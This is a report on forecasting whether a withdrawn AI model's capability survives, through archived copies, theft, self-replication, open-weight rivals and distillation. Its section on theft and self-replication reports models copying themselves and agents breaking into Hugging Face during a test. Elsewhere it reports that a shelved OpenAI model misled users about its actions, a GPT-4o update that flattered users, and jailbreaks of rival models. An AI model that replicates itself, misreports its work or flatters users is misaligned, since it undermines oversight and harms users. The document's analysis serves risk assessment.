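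The forecaster then estimates how likely each holder is to have kept a working copy. Suppose a developer gave the weights to three partners and later asked them to delete the files. If each partner independently has a 10% chance of having kept a copy, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If all three rely on the same backup company, their copies will probably all survive or all be deleted, and the chance will be closer to 10%.

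### Hashes, family records and download counts

A hash is a short string of characters computed from the contents of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, identifies its files by a type of hash called SHA-256. Anyone who has the hash of a withdrawn model can recognise an exact copy, even if the file has been renamed.

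In 2025, Civitai users re-uploaded banned models to Hugging Face, one of the most widely used sites for sharing AI models, under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name therefore turned up nothing. But the archivists had also built an index that could be searched by a model's old name, old address or hash. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found the copies by looking up deleted models in that index.

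Changing a file changes its hash, so a search by hash finds only exact copies. Users often shrink a large model by storing its weights less precisely, convert it to another format, or fine-tune it, and each of these changes the hash. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, extracted training notes from inside add-on files, and deleting one of those notes would change the hash without affecting the model. Add-ons can also be merged into a full model. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, a September survey of image models, found 63 whose makers reported doing this, and a search for the original add-on's hash would miss all of them. An investigator who has the original weights can compare the numbers directly and catch lightly modified versions, but only among files they can find and download.

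To find modified versions, a searcher can list a withdrawn model's declared descendants, because sharing sites let uploaders state which base model they started from. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, uploaders had named the base model for 92% of the models. But people who re-upload banned files have little reason to declare where they came from. A declared descendant may have lost the dangerous ability, or never had it, so it needs its own test. A model made by distillation has its own weights, so it belongs with the rebuilt versions.

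Some developers trace copies of their own work. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had put a long, incoherent string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. A web search for the phrases can turn up unauthorised re-uploads, and the phrases may also trigger automatic removal on sites with strict moderation. This method fails when someone copies the file without its description.

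Download counts give a rough idea of how many people have a copy of a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. The number of people with a copy could be much lower, because one person or automated system may download the same files many times and many people delete what they download. It could also be higher, because people can pass the files to others without adding to the count.

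Download totals that combine several sites are especially unreliable. The models that Wang and colleagues found on CivArchive average about 23,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 for those on Civitai. But CivArchive stores descriptions of models and links to files on other sites. Its download counts probably come from those sites too, so adding them to the sites' own counts would count some downloads twice.

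Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many public copies both missed. For example, suppose a search by hash finds 60 copies and a search by file name finds 40, with 24 copies found by both. The name search found 24 of the hash search's 60 copies, or 40%. If it found the same share of all public copies, there are about 100. The two searches together found 76, which leaves about 24 undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if copies that are easy to find by one method are also easy to find by the other, and it excludes private copies, which neither search can find.

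### A survey of 23,947 image models

Wang and colleagues set out to count image models whose makers advertise them for uses that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. Their data cover eight sites up to 31 May 2026. Two experts sorted the rules of seven sites into ten categories to decide which uses qualified. The eighth site, CivArchive, publishes no content rules.

The researchers searched all eight sites for 99 keywords drawn from the rules, such as "nudify" and "weapon", and collected 42,906 full models and add-ons. They then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to classify these by their descriptions and sample images. GPT-5 identified 28,948 that generate images from text and labelled 23,947 of those with at least one prohibited or restricted use. About 95% of the final set are add-ons.

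Two human experts checked a random sample of 500 models from each of GPT-5's two tasks. On the first task, GPT-5 wrongly included nothing but missed about 10% of the real image generators. On the second, 88% of its labels were correct, and it found 94% of the labels the experts had assigned. Its mistakes included reading a warning against political manipulation as an advertisement for it, and missing a South Korean singer whose name the uploader had written with digits in place of letters. These checks measure how well GPT-5 sorted the search results but can't show how many models the keyword search missed, and Wang and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound.

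The total also includes models for uses that their hosting site allows, because the researchers counted a use if any of the seven sites restricted it. About 76% of the models offer sexual or nude content and 38% infringe intellectual property, often by drawing characters from cartoons and games (a model can have several labels). Only 935 carry the label for likenesses of real people, and 1,105 the label for minors in sexual contexts. Each version of a model, and each copy on a different site, is counted separately, so the 23,947 are listings rather than distinct models.

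Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the models. On prompts that matched the advertised use, another AI model rated their images 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 3.07 for the base models' images. This fits the earlier point that the base model supplies most of an add-on's ability. But a general harmfulness score may not measure what matters most about an add-on that imitates a real person, which is whether the images look like her.

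### What the 40.76% figure measures

Of the 23,947 listings in the survey, 9,760 (40.76%) are labelled as copies of models from elsewhere. CivArchive, which exists to list models from other sites, accounts for 8,318 of these copies. On the other seven sites, 1,442 of the 15,629 listings, or about 9%, are labelled as copies. The 40.76% figure therefore can't be read as the share of models that have a copy somewhere.

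The share of original models that have at least one copy could be higher or lower than 40.76%. Ten mirrors of one popular model would raise the percentage as much as single mirrors of ten different models. But a file re-uploaded under a meaningless name has no mirror label, so it isn't counted. A forecaster who wants the share of models with copies would have to group the listings by hash, treat each group as one model, and count how many groups appear on more than one site.

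Mirror listings also differ in how useful they are. About 69% of those on CivArchive include a direct link to a model file, and the rest link only to a page on another site. Runware and SogniAI, two companies that sell access to image models, offered a combined 3,930 of the surveyed models, nearly all through Runware. These hosted copies may be the most useful kind for someone who can't run a model at home.

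### The day after Civitai changed its rules

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and that month had more new listings than any other in the survey. CivArchive accounted for 62% of them, and 79% of CivArchive's listings that month came from Civitai on 24 April. Nearly half of the month's new listings across all eight sites therefore date from the day after the rules changed.

Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers chose to post their models. Bulk copying by archivists seems more likely. CivArchive exists to preserve models from other sites, and the survey found almost as many new models from Civitai itself in May (446) as in April (451). The timing doesn't prove that the new rules prompted the copying, but coincidence seems unlikely.

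In May, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, under pressure from payment processors, and gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before removal. Users had started an archiving effort on the chat service Discord earlier that month, and the announcement sped it up. According to 404 Media, the Discord channel had hundreds of members, and some shared software that transfers Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches. A forecaster should expect more copies to survive if a developer or site gives notice of a removal, or has a community that wants to keep the files.

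### What share of banned models survives?

Of the 8,318 models on CivArchive, Civitai had already removed 997, or 11.99%, and Wang and colleagues report that these were still publicly accessible. Their abstract describes archiving as "keeping 11.99% of Monets accessible after bans" (Monets is their name for the models in the survey), which is easy to misread as a survival rate. The figure is the share of archived models that Civitai had banned. A forecaster needs the share of banned models that are still available:

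banned share of the archive = 997 ÷ 8,318 = 11.99%

survival rate = 997 ÷ all comparable models that Civitai removed

The survey doesn't give the second denominator, the total number of comparable models Civitai removed. If Civitai removed 2,000, about half of them survived on CivArchive, but if it removed 20,000, only 5% did. The 11.99% figure is the same in both cases. It would fall if CivArchive added thousands of models that Civitai still allowed, even if every banned model remained available.

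To measure survival, a researcher would need a full list of the site's models from before the ban, with a hash for each file. The site would also have to supply a record of removals that separates bans from deletions by uploaders. The researcher could then search for the hash of every banned file several times, perhaps a week, three months and a year after the ban, and download any copies found to check that they work. Searching more than once matters because archivists may still be uploading copies during the first search, and hosts may later take copies down.

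Much of the first requirement is already met. Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 231,252 Civitai models as of 19 January 2025, three months before the rules changed. The records include identifiers, hashes, download counts and a flag for models of real people. After the May ban, Wagner and Cetinic compiled a list of the models that Civitai had deleted and gave it to 404 Media. The list included at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media's reporter found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

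Dividing 5,000 by 50,000 gives a survival rate of about 10%. This is close to 11.99% only by chance, because the two figures measure different things. Both 5,000 and 50,000 are minimums, so the true rate could be higher or lower. It is probably higher, because the reporter searched one index for copies on one host while the archivists were still working. If the reporter looked up only part of the list, the rate among the models checked must be higher still.

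*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an earlier count that used a different method, identified almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly from Civitai's "Celebrity" tag. Wagner and Cetinic's data roughly agree, since about 15% of their 221,304 add-ons, or some 33,000, imitated particular people. The later figure of 50,000 deletions may reflect new uploads or a broader definition.

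By May 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people on eight sites, but their keyword search was poorly suited to finding the models that remained. Most such models carry a person's name, which need not match any of the ten keywords for that category, and the archivists had given their copies generic names. The ban probably made these models harder to come across by accident, but the low count doesn't show that it removed nearly all of them.

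### Many downloads, few archivists

Hawkins and colleagues recorded almost 15 million downloads of the models they counted, an average of about 430 each. If each download has a 0.1% chance of leading someone to post the file again after a ban, the chance that at least one of 430 does so is 1 − 0.999⁴³⁰, or about 35%. If the chance per download is 1%, the result is about 99%. The estimate is very sensitive to this chance per download, which nobody has measured. The average also leaves out large differences between models, some of which depict global celebrities and others people with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

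The calculation also treats the downloaders as independent, but a few dedicated people do much of the archiving. Wang and colleagues traced CivArchive's links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded to 942 repositories (project folders on the site). Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 file names. An obscure model's survival may depend more on whether one of these collectors included it in a batch than on how many people downloaded it.

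This concentration makes the archive easier to remove. If Hugging Face deleted those 942 repositories, many of CivArchive's links would stop working at once. Moderators are unlikely to come across the repositories, because 80% have a missing or empty description. Of those holding surveyed models, only 12% carry the site's warning label for sensitive content. Hugging Face did not respond when 404 Media asked whether it planned to moderate the re-uploaded models. Whether public copies will remain in a year therefore depends partly on what Hugging Face does. If the repositories were deleted, the collectors would presumably keep their own files and could post them elsewhere.

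The 10% estimate is a poor guide to whether copies of a well-known language model will survive. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the weights of WizardLM-2 and withdrew them about a day later, saying it had missed a required toxicity test. Users who had already downloaded the files soon put copies back on Hugging Face. When thousands of people want a particular model, at least one public copy is almost certain to survive, even if the survival rate for obscure add-ons is low.

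The developer of a hosted model can roll back an update. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

### Withdrawn models that the developer keeps

The developer is usually the easiest holder of a hosted model to confirm, because developers have reasons to keep models they no longer offer. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on older models, some users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

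Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of its public models concerns ordinary retirement, when a newer model replaces an older one, but it has no exception for a model that the company withdraws as dangerous. Destroying the weights, one of the shutdown measures that O'Brien and colleagues list, would break the commitment. Unless Anthropic announces an exception, a forecaster should put the chance that it still holds a withdrawn public model at close to 100%.

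A model can also remain available to the public after a company lists it as retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its website could still use the model, and developers could request access through the API. Anthropic has not promised to do this for every model, but it says in *Model deprecations* that it hopes to make past models publicly available again.

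OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how part of an unreleased model can be reused in its successors. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release the model to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued tasks without checking with them, and used outside tools when doing so could be risky. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse Astra's base model for future GPT-6 models.

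A base model is the product of the long first stage of training, before further training shapes its behavior. Reusing it may be reasonable, because Jain's complaints were about conduct, which the later training may have caused. But the base model also contains most of the knowledge in GPT-6.1 Astra, so a successor built on it will probably be at least as capable. A search for the shelved model should therefore cover its base model as well as the finished version. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, so there should be no public downloads to trace, and the search can concentrate on OpenAI and the companies that store its files.

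### Theft and self-replication

Stolen weights are the hardest entry on the list to estimate. The best-known early cases were leaks by people with legitimate access. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These leaks became known because the leakers published the files. A criminal group or state agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of a public leak is only weak evidence that nobody has taken the weights.

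A model might also copy itself. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, given suitable software tools, had started working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The models had access to their own weight files, so they didn't have to steal them. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, split self-replication into 20 groups of skills, such as renting computers and extracting weights. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. It did worse on the hardest versions, and the institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

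Those results are too old to reassure anyone about current models. Digital Trends reports that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. To replicate itself, a model would also need to reach its own weights, move very large files unnoticed and find machines to run them on. If a developer still uses a withdrawn model internally, the forecaster should ask whether the model can reach its weight files from where it runs, and whether anyone would notice their transfer.

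## Estimating how soon the capability is rebuilt or matched

Even if no copy of a withdrawn model survives, a rebuilt or rival model may have the same capability. Rival developers have so far tended to catch up within months. For most capabilities, it is therefore most useful to estimate when an equivalent will arrive and who will be able to use it.

### Marginal risk and the substitution test

For one type of user and one harmful task, a forecaster can express marginal risk, which is what a system adds beyond the available alternatives, as a difference between two probabilities:

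marginal contribution = chance of success with the system − chance of success with the best alternative

A substitution test estimates both. The evaluator gives the withdrawn system and the best remaining alternatives the same tasks, tools and budget, then compares how often each succeeds, how much each success costs and how much skill the user needs. The alternatives include other AI models and whatever people used before, such as search engines, published attack code or a hired hacker.

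In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran tests close to this on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models.

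A patient attacker could make up some of that difference by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 12 attempts give a 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the best closed model. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, the first few failures might alert someone. One success in ten is also weak evidence for a 10% success rate, since the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

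Trying again helps much less when the success rate is close to zero. ExploitBench, a public test, measures how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

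A substitute can cost less to run than the model it replaces. AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also an open model. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker with easy targets might prefer the weaker model on price alone.

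The evaluator also has to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the US models, so ordinary customers would get less from those models than the comparison suggests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and biology tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. A criminal with only customer access may already find the weaker open model more useful than the stronger hosted one, in which case withdrawing the hosted model would take little away from them.

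### Experts and novices

The same substitute can be nearly perfect for one user and almost worthless to another. The figures in this table are invented.

| User | Success with withdrawn model | Success with best alternative | Success without AI | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 75% | 50% | 5 points |
| Novice | 40% | 10% | 5% | 30 points |

Experts can work with a less reliable substitute because they notice and correct its mistakes. Novices can't catch those mistakes, so they need a model that rarely makes them. If the forecaster tested only experts, the withdrawn model would look easy to replace, even though its withdrawal would stop most novices.

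Published tests provide little evidence about this difference. AISI sorts its 70 short cyber tasks into four levels according to the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and eight are for experts with ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2's results show which tasks it can do when AISI runs it, but not whether a beginner could set it up, direct it and recognise a wrong answer. To find out, an evaluator would have to randomly assign novices and experts to the withdrawn model, the substitute or no AI. The two programmers in the example of model M are enough to settle a forecast question, but too few to estimate a success rate.

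The substitute can also be hard to run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that conclusion, but the practical point is sound. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few individuals own.

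A novice without the hardware to run a large open model can pay a company that hosts one, if the company's terms and filters allow the use. Otherwise, the novice must wait for a model small enough to run at home. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A forecast should therefore allow more time for a lone user with a home computer than for a funded group.

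### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. That day's lag is the time since that date, and averaged over the period the lag is four months.

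The result depends on what counts as "significantly better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous rule. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, could count as level with GPT-5.2 even though it scored 151.6 and GPT-5.2 had scored 153.7 in December 2025. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

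Epoch gives two reasons the true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index doesn't include them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an example of the first problem. Z.ai placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

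AISI measured only cyber ability, and put the lag at 4 to 7 months for two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The range mostly reflects differences between two kinds of test, short tasks and simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored below another model of similar age that had never been at the cyber frontier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep following a long plan.

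AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of models from January to September 2025, so by its own measure the gap had narrowed. It warned that the new estimate covers cyber tasks and doesn't support inferences about other capabilities. It also warned that the results are not a prediction of whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

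The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Using a version of Epoch's index built for cyber tests, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. These figures don't show that the gap has widened since May, because the tests are different. Older estimates cited by Casper and colleagues put the general lag at 6 to 12 months. A forecaster should use the estimate based on tasks most like the capability in question.

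### From a lag to a date

If the withdrawn model was the first to have the capability, the expected wait for an open equivalent is the lag minus the time since its release:

expected wait after withdrawal = typical lag − time between release and withdrawal

Suppose the developer of model M released it on 1 January 2027 and withdrew it on 1 March. With a lag of 4 months, an open equivalent should arrive around 1 May, 2 months after the withdrawal. With a lag of 7 months, it should arrive around 1 August, 5 months after the withdrawal. Both dates fall before 1 September, when the forecast questions about M resolve.

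If a rival already offers a hosted model that passes the same test, anyone who can use that model has a substitute immediately. Whether a criminal can use it depends on the rival's safeguards. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can patch jailbreaks, so this kind of substitute may later disappear. The forecaster needs a separate probability that the users in question can get past the rival's safeguards on the date that matters.

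The lag starts when the first closed model reaches the capability, which may be before the withdrawn model's release. If another company's model had passed M's test on 1 November 2026, a 4-month lag would put the open equivalent at 1 March 2027, the day of the withdrawal.

An average also leaves the actual arrival date uncertain. A forecaster might treat every day between 1 May and 1 August as equally likely, which gives a probability of about 49% that the equivalent arrives by 15 June. If nothing has arrived by 1 July, the best guess becomes mid-July. But this model also makes arrival by 1 September certain, which is too confident because some capabilities take much longer than average to match. The forecaster could allow for this by reserving, say, 15% for a later date.

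### Why an average can mislead about one capability

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and several closed models the same tests. The scores below are percentages, though what they count differs from test to test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
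| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 had caught up in mathematics, though the scores are so close to the maximum that the test may hide real differences. It scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview at building attacks. CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. These gaps don't show when an open model will match Mythos Preview at building attacks.

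Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai ran the test itself, but its figure for GLM-5.2 is close to the 24% that UK AISI and CAISI gave in their joint assessment. The new score is almost level with CAISI's result for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. On this test the lag was about four months, shorter than the averages suggested.

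Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also report that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and their post defends its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, which has no such stake, reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. If Barry's six to seven months count back from the launch, GLM-5.3's overall cyber ability matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. A forecaster who applied that average to building attacks would have expected a match for Mythos Preview a couple of months too late.

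Estimates of the lag can also be too short. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page, notes that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model had reached 60. The 3.4 months is the time it took to catch GPT-5.4, and the remaining nine points might take much longer. Closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from December, describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Nobody can measure how far open models lag on that capability until one of them solves the network too.

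A better guide is the lag between the first success by a closed model and the first by an open one on the same hard test. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, gives an example. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the firm's CyScenarioBench. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model released in July, has now succeeded too. The lag was roughly half a year, but a first success is a low bar, and Irregular still finds the best closed models clearly more reliable on long operations.

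### Rebuilding by distillation

A group that wants to copy a skill by distillation writes thousands of prompts that call for it, sends them to the original model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad ones, which is easy in programming because a computer can check whether the code works. Finally, it fine-tunes an open-weight model (the student) on the remaining answers.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a smaller model can learn a skill better from a model that already has it than by trial and error. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its own reasoning model. One of the six, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

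Copying also takes far less computation than training a large model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. If we assume that each of the 800,000 examples has 5,000 tokens, one pass through them takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 10,000 times as many.

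Distillation needs the teacher model's answers, and after a withdrawal only saved answers remain. The forecaster should therefore ask how long the model was in service and how many answers any one customer could have collected. If the model refused to write attack code, the saved answers will contain little of it. The student model may still learn general programming and planning from the harmless answers, and then need only a little extra training to carry out attacks.

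### Training without the original

A group with no access to the teacher can train its own model from scratch, which takes a huge body of text, thousands of specialised chips and people who know how to use them. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, training a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro would occupy 10,000 chips for about 28 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost roughly $13 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and further training. The few organisations that can do this are training new models all the time, so they may already be halfway through building an equivalent when a competitor's model is withdrawn.

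The computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3, an open model published 21 months later, scored 133 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many. For this pair, the computing needed for GPT-4's level halved about every eight months or faster. At that rate, a group with a quarter of the original computing has to wait about 16 months to match GPT-4. Published methods also shorten the wait, because groups that know what worked for others can avoid repeating their failed experiments.

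GLM-5.3 shows that a developer may not need a new base model to make a more capable model. According to My Big Plunge, Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base and attributed the gains to much more training on top of it, with more practice tasks and computing power. GLM-5.3 launched 59 days after GLM-5.2. If Z.ai's account is right, an open model that fails a dangerous-capability test today may be about two months of further training away from passing it. Anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights, so another well-funded group could attempt the same thing.

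### Allegations of distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That would be 20 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its student models in 2025. The evidence is in Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect, and the company gains commercially if governments act against its rivals. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, but his accusation isn't an independent finding.

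The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's test results lend the accusation some support. Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at building attacks, as one would expect if Moonshot had copied a model whose safeguards block such work. The same pattern would also appear if Moonshot had spent less effort on cyber training. GLM-5.2 was similarly uneven, and Z.ai says it closed much of the gap by training the model further. UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3's capabilities and made no finding about how Moonshot had trained it.

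Better evidence would come from an independent party comparing the teacher's logs with the student's training data. Similar wording in the two models' answers is weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude and other models, and any new model will have been trained on some of it. The allegations matter for a forecast about a withdrawn model mainly because they show that large collections of its answers may well exist.

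### Judging each system against the alternatives

The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is partly about fairness. If ten models can explain the same attack, it makes little sense to blame one of them, and withdrawing it inconveniences its honest users without stopping attackers. Looking at marginal risk also keeps attention on the systems that do add to the danger. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss-120b.

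The same reasoning causes trouble when developers apply it to a long series of releases. Suppose the best public model solves 2 of the 40 tasks in M's test, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 4 tasks to what is already available. Three companies in turn each publish a model that solves 3 more tasks than the previous best. Every release passes the rule, and each company can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but the best public model now solves 11 tasks, past the threshold of 10 that counted as dangerous. After ten such releases, the figure is 32.

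The regulator could catch this by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what was available on 1 January 2027 or what people can do without AI. But this would be unfair in its own way, because the company that exceeds the limit would be blocked for a small improvement, while the companies that made most of the progress would not be, and their models would stay available. Tse and colleagues suggest acting at lower capability levels for open models, because the developer can't add controls after release. That leaves a margin for later improvements, but the regulator would still have to choose a baseline.

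Even a few months' delay can be useful, so the argument that someone else will soon release an equivalent anyway is also weaker than it seems. Fasano and colleagues say that selected partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. If every developer releases early because it believes a rival is only four months behind, the delay will disappear.

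If five hosted models can all write working attacks, a substitution test will show that withdrawing any one of them achieves almost nothing. Withdrawing all five might achieve a great deal, provided no open model can write such attacks. A forecaster assessing one withdrawal should therefore run the test twice, first with every rival available and then without the rivals that the same authority could also restrict.

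## Estimating whether removal reduces harm

A substitution test shows whether people could get the same help elsewhere after a withdrawal, but not how many will. Some will switch to another system within a day, some will need months, and some will give up. The harm a withdrawal prevents depends on the sizes of these groups, which no published study appears to have measured for an AI model. Criminologists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, trying to estimate how much crime prison prevents when somebody else may commit the crime instead.

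### How much crime prison prevents

Incapacitation means preventing harm by making an offender or a system unable to act. A burglar in prison can't break into houses, whether or not prison reforms him. Avi-Itzhak and Shinnar (1973) proposed a mathematical model of this effect in *Quantitative Models in Crime Control*. Shinnar and Shinnar (1975) simplified the model for policymakers in *The Effects of the Criminal Justice System on the Control of Crime*.

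In the model, an offender commits λ crimes a year while free. Each crime leads to a conviction with probability q, each conviction leads to prison with probability J, and each prison stay lasts S years on average. The offender therefore spends an average of 1 ÷ (λqJ) years free between stays, then S years inside. The share of time he spends free is also the share of his potential crimes that he still commits:

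share still committed = 1 ÷ (1 + λqJS)

*Selective Incapacitation* (Greenwood and Abrahamse, 1982), a RAND report, gives the example of an offender who commits 10 crimes a year while free. Each crime carries a 3% chance of conviction, and each conviction carries a 50% chance of two years in prison. On average, he is free for about 6.7 years between prison stays, so prison reduces his crimes by 23%.

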